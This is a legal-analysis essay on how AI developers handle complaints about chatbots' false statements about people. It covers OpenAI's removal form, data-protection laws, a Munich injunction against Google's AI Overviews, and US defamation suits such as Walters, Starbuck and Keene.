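Opening the form to people without accounts is an important concession, but they may not have the links to conversations that it requests. A man who learns from a neighbour that ChatGPT calls him a murderer has no link unless the neighbour shares one or he reproduces the answer himself. In an earlier version of the form, quoted by The Decoder, OpenAI warned that it might not process incomplete requests. A screenshot or the exact wording of the question and answer should be enough to start an inquiry.

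Proof of identity is easier to defend. Without it, anyone could suppress information about a politician or a business rival by pretending to be them. But someone who objects to OpenAI's handling of their data has to send the company more data, possibly including a passport. OpenAI accepts alternatives to a government-issued document, which helps, but the page gives no examples.

#### Who has to prove what

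OpenAI asks people who dispute a statement to explain why it is wrong and to provide reliable evidence. It judges accuracy from the information in the request and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". That is reasonable when two people disagree about what happened at a board meeting, because OpenAI has no witnesses to call and no particular skill in settling such disputes.

Asking the person for proof is much less reasonable when the model has invented the claim. A clean criminal record certificate would help Holmen show that he did not kill his sons, but someone falsely accused of an affair or of mistreating staff may have no comparable document. OpenAI could check whether the statement has any source, without having to find out what really happened, by looking at the pages ChatGPT retrieved and searching the web for support. If it finds nothing, it has no good reason to let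 ChatGPT keep making a serious accusation against a named person. This would not settle every case, but OpenAI would take the first step, which it is better able to do than the person complaining.

OpenAI's factors for assessing requests seem designed mainly for true information. The company considers the person's role in public life, how old and how sensitive the information is, whether it came from an official source, whether the person was a child at the time, the effect on the person, and any public interest in the information. These factors are sensible for a real conviction from 20 years ago, but a made-up conviction has no age to consider and no public interest to weigh.

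Accuracy is also on the list. According to the page, clearly incorrect information "may weigh in favour of removal", but no single factor is decisive. OpenAI adds that one heavily weighted factor can outweigh several others, so a reviewer could still readily remove a false claim that someone committed murder. It would be better to have a simpler rule under which OpenAI stops any false and damaging factual claim about an identifiable person, and weighs the factors only when a claim is true or honestly disputed.

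#### What a successful request achieves

On its help page, OpenAI promises to keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers. It does not promise to change the model, and it warns that the information will remain on websites and in search engines. Both privacy policies invite requests for "correction or removal" of inaccurate output, but OpenAI considers them in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". That phrase lets the company decide that a correction is too difficult, much as it did with Schrems. The Italian condition had a similar but narrower exception, because OpenAI had to erase the data whenever correction was impossible.

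Neither policy covers content that OpenAI processes for business customers, including companies that build their own products on its models, so a person may have to complain to those companies separately.

The missing deadline matters less in Europe, where the GDPR's one-month limit applies whether or not OpenAI mentions it. The Europe policy lists statutory rights that people have outright. One is the right to object to processing based on OpenAI's legitimate interests, which is the legal basis OpenAI gave the Garante for training. The US policy lists rights that people "may" have depending on where they live. An American can send the same request to the same address, but may have no legal right to a particular result.

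The help page mentions no internal appeal. Someone who is refused can write back, but the only route OpenAI describes is a complaint to a data protection authority. For most Europeans, that complaint would end up in Dublin, where Holmen's has been pending. A second reviewer at OpenAI would be far quicker and could catch simple mistakes, such as confusing the complainant with a namesake.

The form is based on privacy law, so it doesn't seem to help a firm whose products ChatGPT describes as dangerous, though a director of the firm could use it to complain about a claim that she committed fraud.

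### Laws that require a channel

The Italian conditions applied to only one company. Several laws impose related duties more widely, but none is well suited to false answers about non-users.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets people complain directly to an organisation that they believe has breached data protection law in handling their data. The organisation must make complaining easy, for example by providing an electronic form. It must acknowledge the complaint within 30 days, then respond and report the outcome without undue delay, though the Act sets no fixed deadline for the outcome. Non-users can complain because the right belongs to the person whose data is at issue, customer or not. The Act gives companies no right to complain about statements made about them.

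Article 15 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers of services to the public in China to offer a convenient way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, and deal promptly with complaints from the public. Article 11 requires them to act promptly on people's lawful requests to correct or delete personal information. These duties are close to what a non-user needs. Other countries could usefully copy the requirement to publish response times, although each provider chooses its own. Article 18 gives users the right to complain to the authorities about a service that breaks the rules, but it does not mention the people whom the service describes.

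California's privacy law gives residents the right to have larger businesses delete their personal information and correct inaccuracies in it. A business normally has 45 days to respond and can extend this once by another 45. The deletion right covers only information that the business collected from the person, so it doesn't cover a claim that a model made up or learned from a website. The correction right is more promising, but it applies to information that a business "maintains". A 2024 amendment clarified that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it, which strengthens the argument that a developer maintains the associations in its model. It is much less certain that a developer maintains a sentence its model makes up anew for each reader. The law also excludes much publicly available information, but a developer would have difficulty arguing that this exclusion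 covers a claim its own model made up.

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act allows any person or company to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, if they have grounds to believe that someone has infringed it. The complainant does not have to be a user or even the person harmed. Finding an infringement is difficult, because the Act has no general rule that a chatbot's statements about people must be true, and its accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The authority only has to take a valid complaint into account in its supervision, and Article 85 does not entitle the complainant to a correction.

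## Two Munich publishers against Google's AI Overviews

A company that cannot get a correction under the GDPR or the AI Act can still sue in Germany's civil courts, which protect its reputation under its right of personality. Two Munich publishers did this in 2026, after Google's AI Overviews connected them with scams. One combines twelve publishing brands and sells their books and magazines through an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The other belongs to the first and publishes under the name GeraMond.

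On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted two publishers most of the interim injunction they had asked for against Google (LG München I, 2026, case 26 O 869/26). The judgment describes how Google handled the publishers' complaint and examines the overviews claim by claim.

### From the first overview to Google's reply

On 20 January, someone searched for the shop's name together with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam and included advice on what to do about it. A second search on 26 January returned a different text that repeated the core accusation and added that the business billed people for services after telephone calls that had never taken place.

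These were merging errors. The overviews attributed other firms' alleged practices to the publishers, which had no connection with those firms. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

On 2 February the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google, by letter and by email, demanding that it stop showing the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it did so again. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed to a web form. The publishers resubmitted the complaint through the form. On 10 February a search still produced an overview with much the same content. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

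By the time of the judgment, the same search returned different overviews, which included a warning not to confuse the business with the dubious firm mentioned in similar contexts. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning, so it is unclear whether the complaint contributed. When an overview has confused two firms, a correction like this can be better than just removing the accusation, because readers who have already seen it learn that it concerns somebody else. But the correction also keeps the publisher's name next to the other firm's.

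The publishers had a lawyer and persisted after being sent to a web form, but someone without a lawyer might have given up. The court later counted both the email and the form as notice, so a developer that turns away a complaint sent to the wrong address may still be held responsible for knowing about it.

### Why the court treated the overview as Google's own statement

German law distinguishes between those who cause an infringement directly and those who only contribute to it. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the courts have long put ordinary search engines in the second group. A search engine that only links to other people's pages has to act once it receives notice of an obvious violation. Google argued that the same rule should apply to its overviews because they summarise what third parties have published.

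The court disagreed and held Google directly responsible. It noted that the overviews answered the query in their own words, arranged the material under their own headings and gave advice. Above all, they contained claims found on none of the linked pages, namely that the publishers were connected with the other firms and frequently switched between names. The court attributed the text to Google because Google had chosen to offer the feature and only Google could influence its algorithms.

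The unsupported claims are the stronger reason to treat an overview as Google's own statement. Every summary uses new words, so a rule based on wording alone could make Google responsible for a faithful summary of a newspaper report. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's analysis that is more sympathetic to Google, points out that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, and questions whether putting the result into sentences should make it the provider's own statement. But when none of the pages contains the accusation, it is hard to attribute it to anyone but Google.

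Google also argued that users know they should not trust AI text blindly and can check the links. The court accepted that this might be true but did not think it removed liability. Under German press law, a publisher is responsible for a front-page headline that makes a complete claim on its own, even if the article inside contradicts it, because some people read only the front page. The court applied the same reasoning to the overviews, which read as complete answers and contained no hint that they might be unreliable. It added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. In the United States, at least one court has given more weight to warnings that AI text may be unreliable.

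### Comparing the overview with its sources

The rule that search engines only have to act on obvious violations comes from a 2018 decision of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The court gave two main reasons. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who write the pages it finds, so it can't investigate what they say. People also need search engines to find anything on the internet, so the law should not impose duties that would endanger search engines.

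LG München I found that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. The ordinary list of links already makes the internet usable, and the overview is an extra. Google can also check an overview without contacting anybody, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. The court found that Google had not done this even after the publishers complained.

It also worried about a gap in protection, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites for claims those websites had never made. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to deal with a false claim that took some work to recognise.

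A reviewer could easily have made this comparison by searching the law firm's article for the publishers' names, which do not appear in it. That would have been enough to reject the claims based on the article, without investigating how the publishers treat their customers.

The method works only if the system used pages and the developer has a record of which ones, preferably with their contents at the time, because pages change. The comparison can find a misread page or a confusion between two firms, but not a false accusation that appears on the page itself.

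The court said the duty to check might begin only with notice, but it did not need to decide this because Google had received notice twice. It still refused Google the protection of the notice-and-takedown rules for hosts and search engines, so a developer cannot safely assume that it has no liability until someone complains. Grünecker suggests that the duty to check after notice may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview is. This seems right for complaint handling, because even if a higher court decides that overviews are not Google's own statements, it could still expect Google to open the linked pages once someone has identified a false sentence.

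### Who had to prove what

In interim proceedings, German courts require parties to make their facts credible rather than fully prove them, and a sworn declaration can be enough. The publishers submitted one stating that they had no connection with the firms named in the overviews. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the declaration came from the German publishers' and booksellers' association. Google responded that it did not know whether a connection existed, and gave no substantive reason to think one did. The court therefore treated the claimed connection as untrue.

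For factual claims that seriously damage a reputation, the court applied a principle from criminal defamation law, under which the party making the claim has to show that it is true. Google therefore had to show that the publishers ignored letters they received.

| Claim in dispute | How the court treated it | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected with the other firms | Fact | Sworn declaration, with no substantial reply from Google | Prohibited |
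| Known for scams or dubious practices | Opinion | It rested mainly on the false connection | Prohibited |
| Lures customers into subscriptions they did not knowingly take out | Opinion | The customer reviews did not support it | Prohibited |
| Bills people after telephone calls that never took place (first publisher only) | Fact | The cited article was about someone else, and Google offered no evidence | Prohibited |
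| Demands payment twice, keeps changing names, withholds paid content, cannot be reached | Damaging facts | Google had to show truth and failed | Prohibited |
| Works with a particular debt collector | Fact, but not damaging enough to shift the burden | The publishers had to show it was false, and their declaration did not cover it | Not prohibited |
| Sells subscriptions and collects debts in a dubious way | A conclusion readers might draw | It appeared in neither overview | Not prohibited |

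The court classified the main accusation as an opinion because it mixed facts with judgement. German law protects even harsh and poorly reasoned opinions, so Google might have won on this basis. But the court had to weigh the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression, and an opinion based on false facts carries less weight. The court also gave less weight to an opinion generated by an algorithm, because such an opinion does not express anyone's conviction and Google offers it mainly as part of its business.

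The debt-collection claim shows why it helps to answer every statement separately. A sentence about it in the sworn declaration might have been enough. A developer can help by asking complainants to mark each disputed sentence on the form, so that they don't leave any out by accident.

The publishers also had to show that the overviews had appeared. The court accepted emails with copies of the overviews attached and a printout of a complete page of search results. Google objected that the publishers' request did not identify the search terms, but the court considered the copies precise enough. This is encouraging for people who have only a screenshot, though it is still a good idea to record the query and the date.

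#### Google's case on the customer reviews

Google's best argument concerned the claims that had some basis online. Customers had complained on review sites and forums about subscriptions they had paid for but not received, unjustified payment reminders, poor customer service, and changes of name and web address. Google argued that the overview drew on these complaints and was not recognisably unlawful.

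The court answered that a review by an unknown customer does not establish that its contents are true. Google had not shown that it or its AI had checked the claims at all. Google had also adopted the complaints as its own by turning them into new statements about the publishers. For these claims, comparing the overview with the reviews would not have protected Google.

This is a demanding standard. Unverified reviews can warn people about a dishonest shop, and a search company that had to prove each complaint might leave them out. Grünecker warns that broad liability could encourage overly restrictive moderation. A more careful overview could have reported that some customers on review sites complained of missing deliveries, without stating that the publishers withhold paid content. Readers would then know what the evidence is, and Google could check that statement against the pages. The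 court did not consider such wording, so it is uncertain how much protection it would give.

Google also argued that neither the letter nor the form explained why the remaining claims were false, or why each publisher was affected. The court held that both publishers were recognisable because the first overview named them. Google still had a point, because a reviewer needs to know which sentences are wrong and why. But it could have asked for these details on 2 February, when it replied about the email address, instead of three weeks later.

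### Why the disappearance of the text was not enough

Google argued that there was no risk of repetition and no urgency because the disputed text no longer appeared. The court accepted that the text had disappeared for the time being. But Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the claims, and under German law such an undertaking is normally what removes the risk. Even by Google's own account, nobody could be sure that its algorithms would not produce the same claims again.

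Three searches over three weeks in January and February had produced three differently worded texts, all containing essentially the same accusation. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's commentary, concludes from the judgment that switching off one particular answer is not enough.

The court's injunction prohibits Google from making the listed claims in AI Overviews. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Google can choose how to comply, for example by blocking the claims, excluding a source or changing how the overview is written. A company may understandably hesitate to promise, under threat of a penalty, that a system which writes new text for each search will never repeat a claim, but the court did not consider this a reason to leave the risk with the publishers. It refused to limit the injunction to Germany and ordered Google to pay 80% of the court costs,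 with each publisher paying 10%.

### The Berlin and Hamburg decisions

Four days later, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, rejected a perfume company's request for an injunction over AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search function. When users asked for "scent twins" of the company's perfumes, Google's AI listed cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. The company claimed this infringed its trademarks and was unfair competition.

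Under EU trademark law, the company had to show that Google used the brand names in its own commercial communication. The court found that Google did not. It reasoned that a reasonably observant user would see the AI text as a new format for search results, summarising other websites, and that Google did not steer the content, which depended on what third parties had published. The competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller are not competitors, and because Google was not involved in selling the imitations.

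SKW Schwarz argues that the two rulings need not contradict each other, because the perfume answers in the Berlin case largely reflected the search results, whereas the Munich overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the search results. The legal questions also differed, since the Berlin case concerned the use of a brand name in one's own advertising and the Munich case concerned false accusations. That explains the different outcomes, but the courts still disagree about the technology. The Munich court treated Google's control over its algorithms as a reason to hold it responsible, while the Berlin court thought Google had no decisive influence over the result and that users would understand this even without an explicit reference to a source.

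The Berlin court did not address what Google must do after a complaint. The perfume company had sent a warning letter, but it expressly told the court that its case was not about whether Google had wrongly failed to act after being notified. The ruling is therefore weak support for a developer that ignores a specific report of a false statement.

An earlier order from Hamburg's regional court (LG Hamburg, 2025) is closer to the Munich case. In August 2025, the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok publicly replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. The list included Campact, a German campaigning association, and Grok claimed that a large share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly. The court put the burden of showing that the claim was true on xAI because the claim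 was damaging in its context. xAI had an opportunity to respond but submitted nothing on the point, so the court prohibited the claim on 23 September 2025.

The court did not think it mattered that an AI had written the post. Grok described its own statements as based on facts, so users would be inclined to believe them, and xAI had adopted the statement by presenting it on the account. The order is only a few paragraphs long and does not discuss source comparison. But it allocates the burden of proof much as the Munich court did, which makes it risky for a developer not to respond to a damaging claim.

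Campact also had an advantage that most non-users lack, because the exchange was public on X. That is how it found out about the statement, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI*. The post was still online when the court decided.

### The appeal

*Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reports that Google disagreed with the judgment and planned to appeal, saying the case concerned narrow errors and not how AI Overviews work in general. No court appears to have ruled on an appeal yet. Because these are interim proceedings, an appeal would end at Munich's higher regional court and could not reach the Federal Court of Justice.

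The Federal Court of Justice may address the issue through a different case. Vetrugno notes that on 12 May 2026 the higher regional court in Hamm imposed a similar responsibility for AI output under unfair competition law and allowed an appeal to the federal court. A ruling by the federal court could settle when German law treats AI-generated text as the provider's own, although it might not settle how a developer should check a complaint about someone's reputation.

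## American defamation suits and what a warning to the developer changes

The Munich publishers won their injunction without proving what anyone at Google knew. In the United States, a person who sues over a false statement normally also has to prove that the publisher was at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. A public figure has to prove "actual malice", which means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and doesn't require spite.

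In a case about a newspaper, the US Supreme Court based the actual malice rule on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written about AI and libel since 2023, thinks the rule should protect AI companies too. In *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, he argues that AI output should get as much First Amendment protection as the output of the *New York Times*.

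A chatbot has no state of mind for a court to examine, so the question is what people at the developer knew. They usually know nothing about a particular answer, because the model wrote it for one user and no employee read it. But if someone complains about an accusation and the model later repeats it, the developer can no longer easily argue that it didn't know.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against Washington state's attorney general. He pasted parts of the court complaint into ChatGPT and got accurate summaries. He then gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT replied that it could not open links, but after further attempts it produced a summary. According to the summary, the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money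 as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer.

The real lawsuit contained no such accusation. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and already had a copy of the complaint, and he established within about 90 minutes that the story was false. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 the court granted OpenAI summary judgment, deciding the case on the evidence without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three separate grounds for the ruling.

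The first was that the answer had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. OpenAI warned users about errors, and the chatbot had told Riehl that it could not read the document and that its knowledge ended before the lawsuit began. Riehl also knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up.

OpenAI also won on fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts to prevent such errors industry-leading. He argued that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew that it invents things. The judge rejected this because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however much care it took. As a public figure, Walters also had to prove actual malice. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*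 quotes him arguing that OpenAI's own warnings proved actual malice, since the company kept telling users that ChatGPT's statements were unreliable.

The judge wanted evidence about this particular statement. According to AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), she found "no evidence that anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer Riehl received would probably be false.

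The last ground was damages. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He could not get punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff, because Georgia law requires a plaintiff to request a correction first and he had never asked OpenAI for one.

A complaint could have strengthened parts of Walters's case. If he had reported the accusation and ChatGPT had then repeated it to someone else, he would have had the kind of evidence of the developer's knowledge that the judge found missing, and he would also have met Georgia's condition for punitive damages. But he sued over one answer to one reader, so the case does not show how a court would treat a falsehood repeated after a complaint.

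Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the suit was so weak that it offers only limited lessons. He says that if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, such suits are pointless. He also notes that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry standard by which the court judged its care. And he reads the decision as implying that steps against hallucinations rule out actual malice. Courts would go too far if they applied that rule after a complaint, because a developer can work hard to reduce errors in general and still know about a specific one that it has left in place.

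### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, did complain repeatedly before suing Google. In December 2023 he learned that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution if asked. *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), a ruling by a Delaware judge, recounts what he says happened next. These are Starbuck's allegations, which the judge had to accept as true for the time being.

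| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 December 2023 | Starbuck posts on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asks for a correction. A Google employee contacts him the same day and they go on to exchange emails. |
| 8 February 2024 | Google combines Bard with its newer system, Gemini. |
| 22 February 2024 | Starbuck posts again, tagging a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then follows him on X. |
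| 24 February 2024 | The employee writes that she tried to help without success and has resigned. |
| 31 July and 12 August 2025 | Starbuck sends two letters, which reach Google's legal department. |
| 14 August to 17 October 2025 | Google's AI produces the 22 outputs over which he is suing. |
| 22 October 2025 | Starbuck sues Google. |

Nine of the 22 outputs accused Starbuck of sexual misconduct, in some cases against a minor. Four linked him to the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Others said he had a criminal record or described the abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist. The last said he had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to reckless endangerment. Google does not claim that any of this is true.

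Starbuck had already sued Meta over its chatbot's false claim that he took part in the riot. He filed that suit six months before the one against Google and later dropped it, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck’s AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025) describes it as settled. Either way, the case ended without a ruling on whether Meta was liable. News coverage of it may have put Starbuck's name next to the riot in text that Google's AI later used, but the Delaware opinion does not confirm this.

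Google asked the court to dismiss the case. As Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters, Google argued that Starbuck had misused its tools to make them hallucinate and had not named anyone who was misled. On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss any part of the case.

#### What the court held about the warnings

Neither side gave Adams the two letters, so she did not know their contents. She held that Starbuck did not have to attach them. The case could continue because the letters might have identified the same accusations as the later outputs and reached the people responsible for Google's AI, and those people might have done nothing although they could have acted.

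Google objected that the letters had gone to its lawyers, not its engineers. Adams found no binding authority that required Starbuck to notify the engineers, and she was not convinced that the legal department had no responsibility for what the AI produced. However, American law requires actual malice to be "brought home" to particular people in an organisation. To win, Starbuck will have to prove what the responsible individuals knew, and a letter they never saw would do little to prove that.

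Adams also let Starbuck rely on his posts about Bard, partly because Google had merged Bard into Gemini. The posts seem to be weaker evidence than the letters. Someone who learned in 2023 that Bard had linked Starbuck to a white supremacist would not know that Gemini would invent a shooting in 2025, though they would have reason to check what Gemini wrote about him.

The letters could have the same problem. Both predate all 22 outputs, but they prove that the developer knew about an accusation only if they described it. If the first letter denied that Starbuck was at the Capitol, the four later claims that he was there would be strong evidence for him. But the claim about the shooting might have been new and unreported.

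Google argued that Starbuck should also have explained how the company could have fixed the problem. Adams answered in a footnote that she knew of no binding case requiring this at the pleading stage. Not requiring it then is sensible, since non-users cannot tell where an error came from. Once there is evidence about how its system works, Google can still argue that the problem was hard to fix.

#### Why the ruling decides so little

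A motion to dismiss tests only the pleadings, the written claims that begin a case. In Delaware, a claim survives if the plaintiff could possibly win, which is an easier test to meet than the federal one. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, describes the state's pleading rules as unusually permissive. Google assumed for this motion that AI output can be defamatory, so Adams did not decide that either. At trial, Starbuck will need clear and convincing evidence of actual malice.

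Some of his allegations are unlikely to survive until then. He says Google's AI admitted giving 2,843,917 users false statements about him and having a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google executives dislike. Adams accepted that the AI might have access to such information. More probably, it made up these answers, as it made up the shooting. Google's own records would be much better evidence of how many people saw the accusations.

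Starbuck also says two people approached him in person about what Google's AI had told them. One asked whether the assault allegations were true, and the other apparently believed he had joined the riot. If he can find them and they testify, they would help answer Google's point that no one was misled. Non-users who query the chatbot themselves can use screenshots to show what it can produce, but defamation requires that someone else received the statement.

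The case now moves to discovery, in which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses. Starbuck may then learn who at Google read his letters and what they did about them.

### Keene v. Google

James Keene's allegations show more clearly how a false statement can return after a complaint. Keene helped the FBI while in prison on drug charges, a story that Apple TV dramatised in *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google said he was serving life without parole, citing Wikipedia, and later said the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article made no such claim. The life sentence is probably that of Larry Hall, the suspected serial killer whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, so Google seems to have merged details about the two men.

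Keene says he complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June 2025. He also says Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error by its AI. He alleges that on 15 June 2026 an AI Overview again described him as serving life without parole, this time in Butner, North Carolina. In July an overview called him a "successful drug/gun dealer", and in late September others described him as a former drug "kingpin" with a weapons conviction. Keene says he never sold guns, was never charged with a weapons crime and was never a kingpin. He accuses Google of failing to take reasonable steps for 17 months.

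The life sentence claim is the most useful part of Keene's case on notice, because it appeared again after he reported it. The gun and kingpin statements are different errors that distort his real criminal record, and a filter for the words "life sentence" would not have caught them.

In September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin, of the federal court in Chicago, let part of the case proceed. Bot Mutiny reports that he treated Keene as a limited public figure, so Keene must prove actual malice. He could not dismiss the case on the basis of a disclaimer because the parties disputed whether one had appeared. This result is somewhat more significant than Starbuck's because federal courts require a plausible claim, not just a possible one, but it is still a ruling on allegations. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October, and Google had not answered it when Bot Mutiny reported on it the next day.

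### Wolf River Electric and Ashley MacIsaac

Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, and four of its officers sued Google in March 2025. An AI Overview had falsely stated that the state's attorney general was suing the company. According to Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models*, the plaintiffs say that none of the linked websites reported such a lawsuit. As in Munich, a reader could have checked the accusation by opening the links.

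Since then, the parties have spent much of their time arguing about which court should hear the case. The Mealey's article *Google's Removal Of AI Defamation Case Untimely, Judge Says* reports that a letter from Wolf River claimed more than $24 million in damages. The federal judge held that Google had waited too long after that letter to move the case to federal court, and sent it back to Minnesota's state court. No court appears to have ruled on whether the overview was defamatory. If the state court decides that Wolf River is not a public figure, the company may have to prove only negligence, which would make the case a better guide for ordinary non-users than Starbuck's or Keene's.

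The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert in December 2025 after the organisers read an AI Overview that falsely called him a sex offender. He sued Google in Canada but later discontinued the suit. Canadian law does not require public figures to prove actual malice, so a ruling could have shown how such a claim fares when the developer's knowledge matters less.

### How far disclaimers protect a developer

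In Keene's case, Google tried to extend the first ground of the Walters decision to search. It argued that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, because they come with disclaimers (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). The Munich court rejected a similar argument.

Riehl was unusually sceptical and had the real document in front of him. Someone who looks up a solar company before signing a contract probably has neither his knowledge nor his reasons to doubt the answer. Applying the Walters decision to that person would require evidence that they saw a warning and treated the accusation as a guess because of it.

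The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models* also argues that a disclaimer cannot waive non-users' claims by contract. Users may give up some of their own rights when they accept a chatbot's terms, but the person described has not accepted those terms. The disclaimer can help the developer only by changing how readers understand the answer.

Like Binns and Edwards, Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects this effect to weaken as people trust AI more. If so, a model that rarely makes mistakes could be more dangerous to the few people it still describes falsely, because readers would have less reason to doubt it.

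### Section 230

All of this assumes that defamation law applies to AI developers. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Anyone suing over a defamatory social media post therefore generally has to sue its writer rather than the platform.

Section 230 protects platforms even after a complaint. In Zeran v. America Online (1997), an anonymous user posted Kenneth Zeran's telephone number in fake advertisements for offensive T-shirts. Zeran complained to AOL, but similar posts kept appearing. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his suit even though AOL had received notice. It reasoned that liability after notice would push services to delete whatever anyone complained about and discourage them from looking for problems themselves, since anything they found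 would also count as notice. If Section 230 covers chatbot answers, a warning to the developer changes very little in American law.

Volokh and Bambauer argue in their Hoover Institution discussion that Section 230 does not cover answers that AI systems generate. It protects a service only for information that others provide, and a company helps create an answer when its own model composes it. This argument is strongest for invented accusations, such as the shooting in Starbuck's case, because no one else wrote them. It is weaker when an AI summary accurately repeats a false claim from a website, and weakest when the system quotes the page. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) likewise concludes that whether Section 230 applies depends on the technical details of each system.

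Courts have only begun to deal with the question. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes a ruling in *Bouck* that let claims proceed on the theory that a platform's generative AI tools can make it a "creator" of unlawful content. That case concerned advertising, and the ruling, again on a motion to dismiss, does not bind other courts. Google's three arguments for dismissing Starbuck's suit did not include Section 230, so Adams did not rule on it.

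### Volokh's proposal to block reported falsehoods

*Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) proposes a duty called notice-and-blocking. It starts when someone tells a developer that its system is making a specific false statement about them, for example that they were convicted of fraud, with a citation to a newspaper article that does not exist. The developer can check whether the article exists and then add a filter outside the model to stop the system from repeating the claim. If the developer does nothing within a reasonable time, it is knowingly letting its system spread a falsehood, and even a public figure can then prove actual malice.

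The developer would not have to prevent every error in advance. This addresses the judge's worry in the Walters case that liability would make it impossible to run a chatbot. Courts could also handle such claims manageably, by looking at what the person reported, what the developer checked and how quickly it acted.

Volokh accepts that liability for AI output could be costly, in part because judges and juries without technical training might have to decide which designs are feasible. This is a bigger problem for negligence suits about how a developer built its model than for suits about an ignored complaint. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, he also expects many more claims, "sound or not", once courts allow any. Lawsuits have been few so far, and two that he mentions in Reason's *Large Libel Models* were, by his count, only the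 eighth and ninth in US courts. But complaints are much cheaper to make than lawsuits, and Google's millions of delisting requests suggest how many complaints a well-known form could attract.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The First Stab Theory* considers another objection, which it calls perhaps the strongest argument for immunity. The objection is that an AI answer can be a valuable first attempt at research, which the user then checks and improves. But an employer who reads that an applicant was convicted of fraud may move on to the next applicant without checking. And once a developer has confirmed that the conviction is invented, it has no good reason to keep offering the claim as a starting point.

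The danger of abuse seems more serious. A real fraudster could report true statements as false, and a cautious developer might block them without checking, because it could be sued for keeping a false statement but usually not for removing a true one. The Zeran court had the same worry about platforms. Volokh's rule imposes liability only for false statements, so a developer that investigates and finds good evidence for a statement should be safe, but it might not bother to investigate.

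Starbuck's case also shows the limits of blocking specific statements. Even if it recognised every wording, a filter for the claim about the Capitol riot would have stopped only four of the 22 outputs. The others described different crimes and victims. After several unrelated invented claims about the same person, a reasonable developer would do more than block each one. It could block any accusation of a crime against that person unless a reliable source supports it.

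### Whether it pays to ignore complaints

If knowledge creates liability, a developer might seem better off not reading complaints. The rule that plaintiffs must prove actual malice on the part of the people responsible makes this worse, because a company could send complaints to a department with no power over the model and later argue that nobody responsible knew.

American law limits this strategy. In Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton (1989), the US Supreme Court held that failing to investigate does not by itself prove actual malice, but that deliberately avoiding the truth can. A developer that set up a complaint address and told its staff not to open the messages would therefore be taking a considerable risk, though one that was merely slow or badly organised might avoid a finding of actual malice. Adams's refusal to distinguish Google's lawyers from its engineers makes the strategy riskier,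 at least in the early stages of a lawsuit.

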